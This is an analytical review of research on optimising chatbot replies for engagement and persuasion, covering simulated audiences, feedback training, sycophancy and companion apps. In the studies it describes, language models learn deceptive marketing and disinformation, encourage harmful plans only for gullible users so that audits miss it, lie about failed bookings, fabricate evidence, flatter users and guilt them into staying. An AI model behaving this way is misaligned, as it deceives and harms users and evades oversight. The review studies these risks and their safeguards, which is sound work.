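The study didn't check whether the replies were true. Its closest measure was insincerity, which stayed between 19% and 22.5% under every user signal, so friendlier replies were not more honest. Pang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects such as injustice. They didn't test the selected replies on real users, so nobody knows whether the "any answer" scorer would have gotten more answers.

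Crowd workers seem to have liked the selected replies despite their bad traits. Leaving out replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere increased the lead for "20 words or more" from 12.0 to 15.9 points and the lead for joy from 9.5 to 16.8.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes a model less honest. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

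The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who each wrote down their thoughts and chose a version. In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. This is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-2 winners, with the audience as the scorer.

The second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what all 20 audience members had written. Their written reasons can identify which part of a text worked, which a vote on the whole text can't do. Text feedback did slightly better on average, especially on social media, where models trained with it won 55.0% of their contests against the untrained ones, compared with 54.1% for models trained with the simpler method.

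The abstract reports these results:

- Sales rose by 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- Social media engagement rose by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even split. A "6.3% increase in sales" means that simulated shoppers, who had to buy one of two products, chose the one the trained model pitched 56.3% of the time. Real shoppers can also buy nothing, so the experiment doesn't show that total sales would rise.

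In the abstract, only the social media figures all come from one trained model. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama trained on preferred pitches alone, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In elections, the 4.9% gain also comes from Llama with text feedback, whose disinformation rose by 26.2%. The 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. The abstract therefore overstates the rise in deceptive marketing that accompanied the 6.3% sales gain and slightly understates the rise in disinformation that accompanied the 4.9% election gain.

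The absolute rates give a better sense of scale. GPT-4o judged the models' texts for about 1,000 new items in each task.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Model | Untrained | Trained on preferred texts | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
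| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The flagged share rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, but most of the changes are small. Deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, from about 23 pitches to 27. Disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49, which is the only increase clearly larger than chance would produce. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% on the same task. El and Zou report standard deviations, but these come from running the judge three times and don't account for chance in which items the test contained.

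Deception also explains little of the models' success, since most of the gain came from text that the judge considered acceptable. With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests, 7.5 points above an even split, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose by 3.1 points. If those additional posts had won every contest instead of half, they would account for only 1.6 of the 7.5 points. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives 0.2 of 5.9 points.

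El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly chosen versions, as Lambert recommends, would separate the two effects. Choosing between two posts could have raised Qwen's disinformation rate from 1.66% to at most 3.3%. The rate reached 4.8% with text feedback, so a single round of selection probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

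### What the judge counted as disinformation

El and Zou's test for disinformation is narrow. It used GPT-4o to flag numbers or other quantitative claims absent from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The test would miss an invented quotation, and it would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere. In sales, a trained model described a watch case as silicone. The product description didn't mention the material, so the claim is unsupported, but it could be true.

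El and Zou tested for populism by looking for charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which candidates can use without lying. They count such language as misaligned because it oversimplifies issues and divides people. Readers who disagree can ignore the populism row of the table.

People checked GPT-4o's judgments on 20 examples for each test and agreed with 18 of them, except on unsafe encouragement, where they agreed with 16. A check this small can't rule out that GPT-4o wrongly flags a few percent of harmless texts. It flagged between 1% and 3% of sales pitches, so false alarms could make up much of that total.

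### Do simulated audiences stand for people?

The simulated audience included fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so it was not a sample of voters or shoppers. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

The trained models won at least as often on average with this second audience as with the first, but they became less honest in fewer cases, with the flagged share rising in 13 of 20 comparisons instead of 18. Misrepresentation and populism still increased for both models, while disinformation in elections was unchanged on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. An audience can therefore favour the trained models without rewarding every kind of bad behaviour, and the details of the simulation affect which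 kinds appear.

El and Zou also tested one result on people. In 925 choices, participants preferred sales pitches from Llama with text feedback to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This suggests that the gain in persuasion carries over to people, but the evidence is weaker than 925 independent votes would be, because the choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. The test doesn't show that people preferred the deceptive pitches, because at a rate of 2.6% only about one of the 49 would have been flagged as deceptive.

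Simulated readers may respond differently from real ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* found that Qwen3-8B, asked to choose as a reader, favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less often. Claude Opus 5.5 chose them less often, as real readers did, but the effect was less than half as large. The paper also cites a study in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. Selecting text for simulated readers who are too easily persuaded may therefore favour claims that real readers would question.

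This objection matters less if AI agents do the buying, because the simulated audience would then resemble the real one. El and Zou point out that a shopping assistant may soon read product descriptions on a customer's behalf.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Average rates can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and training then raised the probability of the replies users liked and lowered the probability of those they disliked.

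In the first experiments, every user rewarded some kind of bad behaviour. Before training, the model almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, agreeing with extreme political views, and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

The team then made only some of the users in therapy-style chats "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The model read a description of the user before each chat, and the descriptions of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer presented gameable users as gullible.

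A model that couldn't tell users apart probably wouldn't have behaved this way, because it would have lost the approval of 98 users to gain that of two. Reading the description let the actual model please both groups. An engagement reward model that reads the conversation could also tell users apart when it ranks candidates.

Harm concentrated in a few users is hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot mistreats all of them and nobody else, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the model trained with that share of gameable users from the original model.

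Filtering out obvious harm sometimes produced subtler harm. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk, that training models to be truthful can reward deception that is harder to detect.

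Best-of-n would probably do less damage in this setting, because each round of training here built on the one before.

The main weakness of the study is that the team programmed its simulated users to reward harm. Williams and colleagues call one of their scenarios unrealistic. In it, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The results show what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding answers. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, released five months after the Williams study, may be a milder case from a live product, although its cause is still uncertain.

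### Winning over a simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, a follow-up study from Microsoft Research and Princeton, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to spot than in an open debate. Another Qwen model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict.

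The reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief changed. When the juror initially put the chance of conviction at 10%, training raised the smaller model's average increase in that estimate from 49 to 86 percentage points. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they tried to persuade house buyers and patients, which they had not been trained to do.

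Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 transcripts and compared the persuasion strategies in them with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Transcripts with false information or misrepresentation tended to be among the most persuasive, so a best-of-n system that kept the most convincing of several arguments would tend to select more fabrications. But logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in belief, so a good enough honest argument could still be selected.

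Not all of the fabrication was deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own invented claims as false, even outside the courtroom role. A related problem is that the same model played the juror and audited the arguments for fabrication. As an auditor, it could flag the kinds of claims that had helped persuade it as a juror. Real jurors hear from a defence lawyer, who would have a strong reason to point out such claims.

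### Can a model learn from clicks without learning clickbait?

The Upworthy archive records actual clicks on headlines, so it allows a test with real behaviour. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that training a model with DPO on the winners of Upworthy's A/B tests made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times more common, a larger increase than choosing among four headlines could produce. The model also overused a few words and stopped using many rarer ones. These results fit the jump in "shocking" headlines in *From What Works to Why It Works*, although the two accounts probably describe the same line of research.

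Some of what the model learned may have been noise. Sudhir illustrates the data with two headlines about the death penalty, one of which had a 38% higher click rate, with 26 clicks to the other's 19 from about 3,000 views each. A gap of seven clicks is about what chance would produce between two equally good headlines.

*Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) describes an attempt to teach a model why headlines win instead of having it copy the winners. A language model suggests why one headline beat another, and the researchers test these hypotheses on other A/B results. They use the ones that hold up to guide the training. According to Sudhir, the resulting headlines were more engaging than those from ordinary DPO, kept a richer vocabulary, and won a comparison by human judges. The method also performed well with only a quarter of the A/B tests. These results suggest that copying winners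 is an unnecessarily crude way to learn from clicks, but they didn't come from a live test.

A headline can also be inaccurate without being clickbait. The clickbait detector in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* learned from machine-written examples that exaggerated a headline's style but kept its facts. It can therefore recognise exaggerated wording, but it wasn't trained to detect false headlines written in a calm style.

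Selecting for clicks can encourage invention even without clickbait. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites research in which numerals raised Upworthy click rates by 5.2%. A system trained on clicks could learn to favor headlines with numbers, whether or not the article supports them. El and Zou's disinformation test counted such unsupported numbers, and Kuaishou saw the same risk in its push notifications.

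Some clickbait techniques lose clicks, though, as question headlines did on Upworthy. PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption study suggests* quotes a researcher, Robertson, who expected anger to attract readers but found that sadness did. Robertson suggests that people may click in private for different reasons than they share in public. If so, a scorer trained on shares could rate angry headlines higher than one trained on clicks would. Upworthy was one of the originators of clickbait, so a model trained on its tests partly learns one site's style and the tastes of the readers it attracted.

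### Will audiences punish deception?

Real audiences can find out they have been misled, which is the best reason to expect less deception than the simulations suggest. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims. Williams and colleagues expect that users would eventually discover a false booking. Neither team tested whether being found out would change what a model learns.

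Readers may punish misleading text too late to affect its score. Suppose honest subject lines get clicks from 4% of recipients and misleading ones from 5%, but each misleading email makes 0.5% of the remaining readers stop reading the site's emails. The misleading lines would lead in total clicks for about the first 90 emails, then fall behind. A week-long A/B test would wrongly favor the misleading lines. A reward model trained on single clicks would too, because its labels don't record whether readers later stop reading the emails.

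Measuring retention could reveal some of this damage, just as it changed the ranking of Chai's three scorers. But retention falls only if users notice the deception and mind it. A traveller whose booking doesn't exist will find out at the airport, while someone who reads that a bombing killed 80 people, when it killed 78, will probably never find out. A user who wants approval for a harmful habit may keep coming back to the chatbot that gives it.

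## Do people benefit from what keeps them engaged?

Chai's best scorer kept about 30% more users for a month. That was good for Chai, but whether it was good for the users depends on why they came back. Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that choices show what people value. On this view, someone who keeps returning to a chatbot probably gets more from it than from the alternatives. Critics reply that people also act on impulse and habit, and often return to things they would rather give up.

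Experiments on social media feeds and general-purpose chatbots suggest that what engages people can differ from what they say they want, and perhaps from what is good for them. Companies known to select chatbot replies for engagement have published a good deal about engagement but almost nothing about whether users benefit.

### The case for learning from behaviour

Han and colleagues at Meta argue that annotators are the wrong people to ask because they follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while users have their own goals, contexts and values. The team aims to deliver "utility, delight, and trust to the people actually interacting with the model". An annotator who grades replies for completeness, for example, may mark down a short, warm message that was exactly what a worried user wanted.

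Irvine and colleagues at Chai write that the purpose of a chatbot for casual conversation is to engage and entertain, so engagement is close to being the goal itself. On this view, users' engagement is better evidence that a chatbot is good company than annotators' judgments are.

Behaviour also involves giving something up. A person who spends an hour with a chatbot gives up an hour of something else, but can say in a survey that they prefer documentaries without any such sacrifice. And a company that overrides its users' choices has to substitute someone else's opinion of what is good for them.

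Researchers at both companies treat behaviour as an imperfect guide. Han and colleagues call heart reactions practical proxies and don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. The disagreement is over how large the gap between behaviour and satisfaction is, and whether selecting for engagement widens it.

### How a longer session can leave someone worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents the opposing case mathematically, and introduces it with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, but the host would have seen the same empty bowl.

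Their model assumes a company that wants nothing except to make its users happy, but can observe only what they do. Each user has two selves. A deliberate self decides whether to open the app and wants a limited amount of it. An impulsive self reacts to each item, such as a post or video, and sometimes moves on to the next one before the deliberate self can stop. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the deliberate self still wants more.
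- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Impulse adds another p/(1 − p), which bring no value and cost W each. For a user who opens the app, this gives

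expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items.

| Content | Session length (items) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Not moreish, but the user wants 14 items | 14 | 14 |
| Moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 6 |
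| More moreish (p = 0.9) | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still (p = 0.92) | 0 | 0 |

Two different changes each lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one raises the user's benefit to 14 while the other cuts it to 6. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions keep growing until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

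Even when users don't act on impulse, more engagement can mean less benefit. If each item takes time that the user values at 1, fifteen items worth 1.5 each give a net benefit of 7.5, while ten items worth 2 each give 10. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over several replies would have the same effect.

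In the model, engagement can also be a good target, provided that no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on measuring whether real content meets those conditions. When a reward model is trained on whether users continue, a reply that they valued and a reply that hooked them get the same label. If both kinds are among the candidates, best-of-n sampling picks whichever is better at keeping people there.

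### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Twitter's feed offers a test of this, because its algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. That resembles best-of-n sampling from a very large pool, except that people wrote the candidates. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

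| Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

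These results give both sides of the dispute some support. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the newest-first list, and those choices made them a little happier as well as angrier. But the preference was only 0.06 standard deviations, which is a small lead over a list that isn't selected at all. For political tweets, people preferred the newest-first list. Milli and colleagues point out that the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's own experiments. For political tweets at least, time spent and stated preference therefore favored different feeds.

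Stated preferences have their own faults. When the team reordered each person's 20 or so tweets by how much that person wanted to see them, the feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may not have been many civil tweets from opponents to choose from, because the set was so small and the algorithm had picked about half of it. Even so, people may, on reflection, want a feed that agrees with them.

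The participants came from an online research panel and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also reacted to single tweets, so their responses are weak evidence about lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

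In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch to tensions in what the users themselves engage with, so a better predictor of engagement might not close it.

### Why people return to flattering advice

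Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can't easily tell whether the answer is honest or flattering. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time. The chatbots' average was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the poster 51% of the time.

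The figure for general advice covers only replies that took a clear position. For the typical chatbot, that was 885 out of 3,027 replies. Counting the other replies in various ways changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The team's earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the full results of this experiment.

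| Participant's rating | Flattering version compared with critical version |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Quality of the responses | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

People therefore preferred the version that made them less willing to make amends. A system that selected for high ratings or return visits would probably favour flattering replies. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy had done well on daily return visits.

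The experiment is stronger evidence that people prefer flattering replies than that these replies harm them. The comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from it talking people into guilt. Nobody judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used cases where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Belief in being right was 62% and 43% higher with flattering replies, but those participants were imagining themselves in someone else's conflict. All three experiments measured intentions straight afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone actually failed to apologise or returned to the chatbot.

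Participants mentioned the chatbot's objectivity about equally often whether it had flattered or criticised them, which is a particular problem for the revealed-preference view. A viewer who picks a comedy over a documentary knows which is which, so the choice is evidence of their taste. But a person who returns to a flattering adviser because it seems impartial may have wanted impartial advice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once people can recognise the flattery. However, in one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, knowing that the adviser was an AI didn't help, as the replies had much the same effect when the researchers said that a person had written them.

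### Loneliness, dependence and goodbyes

The best evidence of benefit comes from companion chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites several studies in which people felt less lonely after using a chatbot, even briefly, and one in which chatbot use may have helped prevent suicide. Someone with few people to talk to may need a reply that keeps the conversation going.

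People who benefit from companion apps can also become dependent on them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research on these apps. Skjuve and colleagues found that many users of the app Replika described friendship and emotional support, while some became strongly dependent and found it hard to stop. Liu and colleagues identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Laestadius and colleagues found that people attached to Replika felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed it.

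An operator can't neatly divide such users into those it helps and those it harms, because the same person can belong to both groups. These studies also followed people who had chosen to use the apps, so they can't show whether the chatbot caused the drop in loneliness or the rise in dependence.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomised study that OpenAI and MIT designed to test cause and effect. The study compared a text chatbot with two voice chatbots, one neutral and one designed to be engaging. It also compared personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones. It measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. This design can test whether an engaging voice makes people lonelier than text does, but it can't show whether they would have been better off with no chatbot, because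 it only compares kinds of chatbot use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* argues that heavy use alone can't explain how people fare, since chatbots, like the internet and games, are an absorbing way to spend leisure time. If so, hours of use are a poor measure of both harm and benefit, and an operator has to ask users directly about loneliness and dependence.

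Saying goodbye is one of the few times a user states a preference during a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how six companion apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai and Chai, respond to it. Researchers had a GPT model play the user. After four replies from the app, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. They collected 200 responses from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, while others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

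The study doesn't show that selecting or training for engagement caused these replies, even on Chai's app. The chatbots may have learned them from fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay. But a label like Chai's, based on whether the user keeps talking, would reward them. It would count a guilt-inducing plea as a success whenever the user answered, even in annoyance, and would nearly always count a plain "good night" as a failure. If one of four candidates were such a plea, a scorer that had learned this pattern would choose it. Under the revealed-preference view, a user who answers has changed their mind about leaving, though a user who felt guilty or irritated might disagree.

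### What Chai and Meta measured

None of these studies of flattery, loneliness and goodbyes compared a chatbot with and without selection for engagement. The study of goodbyes did include Chai's app, but a GPT model played the user, so those conversations can't show how real people fared. Chai and Meta have both made this comparison in live tests, but the papers on those tests, by Irvine and colleagues and Han and colleagues, report no measure of wellbeing, regret or life outside the app.

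The closest measure of benefit in either study is Meta's helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements. The score fell as hearts rose. People who trust behaviour can say that users valued a warmth the annotators had overlooked, while others can say that the chatbot became more pleasant and less useful. The data fit both readings because the two sides disagree about the annotators' standards. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependence and relief from loneliness are both most plausible.

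The BlenderBot experiments and *Moloch's Bargain* don't fill the gap, because neither followed real users to see how they fared.

The missing experiment would be cheap for a company that already runs long A/B tests. Chai, for example, could have sent its users a short questionnaire at the end of its thirty-day test. About 1,600 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness. The questionnaire would also have to reach people who had left, because those who remained on day 30 would include both the users the chatbot suited best and those who had become dependent on it. Their answers alone could make the chatbot look better or worse than it is.

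### Is retention a better target than session length?

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users decide deliberately whether to open the app, and impulse only prolongs a session that has already begun. Retention therefore has one clear advantage over session length, which is that return visits contain information about benefit that long sessions don't.

Suppose that users differ in what else they could do with their time, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, and keep the other numbers from the earlier example. When content isn't moreish, everyone uses the app, for ten items on average. When p rises to 0.8, 38% of users stop coming, and the rest stay for 14 items on average. A company that measures only the remaining sessions would report a 40% improvement, even though average use across all the original users fell from 10 items to 8.7. Chai's results loosely fit this pattern, since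 the scorer that produced the longest conversations raised retention the least.

Retention can also miss large changes in benefit. In the model, a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, however small. A user whose benefit per session has fallen from 10 to 1 still comes back every day, until a slight further change drives them away.

People also don't always make a deliberate choice to visit a platform. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people may come across a platform's content inside another app without looking for it. An email or push notification could work similarly, so a visit prompted by a tempting subject line is weaker evidence of benefit than one the user started unprompted. This matters for Nextdoor, which measured the success of its subject lines partly by counting visits.

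The model also leaves out the way past use changes what a person wants later, as it does in addiction. A dependent user may return because staying away has become unpleasant. Liu and colleagues' "satisfied dependents" are probably among a companion app's greatest successes if success is measured by retention.

Evidence from Twitter is another reason for caution. Readers of the ranked feed felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make people feel better on all four measures, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and people should return to what makes them feel good. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the people who had received flattering advice were the ones who most wanted to come back.

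Retention is therefore the better target when people can recognise what is bad for them and are free to leave. It does little for users who mistake flattery for honest advice or have become dependent on a companion. Kleinberg and colleagues propose surveying a small share of users to find out whether satisfaction rises with engagement. Where it does, a company can use its much larger supply of behavioural data. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming, and the company might do more for its users by helping them to stop.

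## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Safeguards can change how a system picks the winner, what its score measures, how the operator checks the results, or what the law allows. Of these, researchers have tested new selection rules most thoroughly, but mainly on maths problems and harmful requests. The best evidence from live products comes from news feeds, which rank posts that people wrote. Hardly any safeguard has a published live test with best-of-n sampling and an engagement reward model, apart from Nextdoor's practice of keeping the user's own words as a candidate.

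### Filtering candidates before ranking

A second model can remove false or unsafe candidates before the engagement reward model ranks the rest. On the neighbourhood website, for example, it could compare each subject line with the post and reject any line that describes something the post doesn't contain. If it rejects every candidate, the system needs a fallback.

Every filter misses some bad texts, and ranking can then make those texts more common among the winners. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) measured this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, using 714 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 responses to each prompt, removed those flagged by the safety model Llama Guard, and ranked the rest with a reward model. A separate classifier judged whether the winners were unsafe.

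With a single candidate, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 candidates, 13.4% of the responses chosen by a reward model called Beaver were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for another reward model, Skywork. The responses and the filter were the same for both models, so the whole difference comes from how they ranked the responses. In most of Beaver's unsafe cases, a safe response had also passed the filter but scored lower. An operator therefore has to test the filter and the reward model together. An engagement reward model could behave like Beaver if misleading text attracts clicks. A small n limits this effect, since choosing among four passing candidates can make misleading ones at most four times as common.

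Filtering also reduces the gain from selection. If a filter rejects half of all candidates regardless of their engagement scores, the expected gain in score from picking the best of four candidates falls from 1.03 to about 0.52 standard deviations, and in 6% of batches no candidate passes.

### Requiring a minimum level of helpfulness

A helpfulness threshold works like a filter but uses a graded score. Only candidates that score above the minimum are ranked on engagement. After Meta's chatbot learned to say unnecessary goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggested a similar rule for training, but they didn't test it.

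*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a softer version for best-of-n, in which the system lowers a candidate's score when its predicted safety cost exceeds a limit. A candidate with a very high reward can still be selected despite this penalty, whereas a threshold excludes any candidate that falls below it, regardless of reward. Both rules depend on the second model. The paper notes that adding candidates leads to the best response only if the reward and cost models are both accurate.

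A threshold also does not correct the scorer's bias in choosing among the candidates that pass. If two replies are both helpful enough and one ends with a needless goodbye, a scorer trained on heart reactions will still pick the one with the goodbye.

### Limiting the number of candidates

Limiting n is the only safeguard that saves money, and it also has some theoretical support. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate in its setting if the reward model orders most pairs of typical outputs correctly and n is well chosen. Choosing n is difficult because the point where extra candidates start to hurt can differ from one prompt to the next.

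Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune, which uses a single sample of outputs to estimate the average true value of best-of-n outputs for any n. Each output in the sample needs a reward score and a trusted judgement of its true value, which could come from people or from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every request. The algorithm weights each output by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of outputs with a lower reward score, so the operator doesn't need a separate experiment for each n.

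Suppose a text's true value equals its percentile up to the 95th, but every text above that is worthless clickbait. The expected value of the winner is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

The value is 0.45 for a single draw, 0.62 for four candidates and 0.39 for 16, so four is the best choice and 16 is worse than no selection.

The sample has to include enough high-scoring outputs. With 16 candidates, half of the winners come from the top 4.2% of the base model's outputs, so 1,000 judgements of random outputs would include only about 42 from that group. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies the closely related problem of how to use a limited number of trusted labels to repair a reward model before optimising against it. In its analysis, the choice of outputs to label determines how far the final result falls short.

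### Choosing less greedily

A system can also choose at random, with odds that favour high scorers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a rule of this kind called inference-time pessimism. It works in three steps:

1. Generate N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. The operator chooses β, and the system sets the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
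3. Go through the candidates in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

In theory the third step uses a fresh batch of candidates, but the experiments reused the first batch. A larger β spreads the weight over more candidates. If the website used the weights directly as odds for its four subject lines, with click rates in percentage points, it would send them this often:

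| Subject line | Predicted click rate | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No water on Alder Street until tonight | 4.6% | 100% | 49% | 32% |
| You won't believe what happened on Alder Street | 3.9% | 0% | 32% | 28% |
| Water main break on Alder Street | 3.4% | 0% | 19% | 24% |
| Hi neighbors, hope everyone is well | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

For β = 1, the weights have to add up to 4, so the cutoff is 2.63. The top line's weight is 4.6 − 2.63 = 1.97, or 49% of the total.

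In this example, the rule makes things worse. Ordinary best-of-four would never send "You won't believe what happened", but with β = 1 the new rule sends it about a third of the time. The rule only limits how heavily the choice depends on the scores and can't identify which line is misleading.

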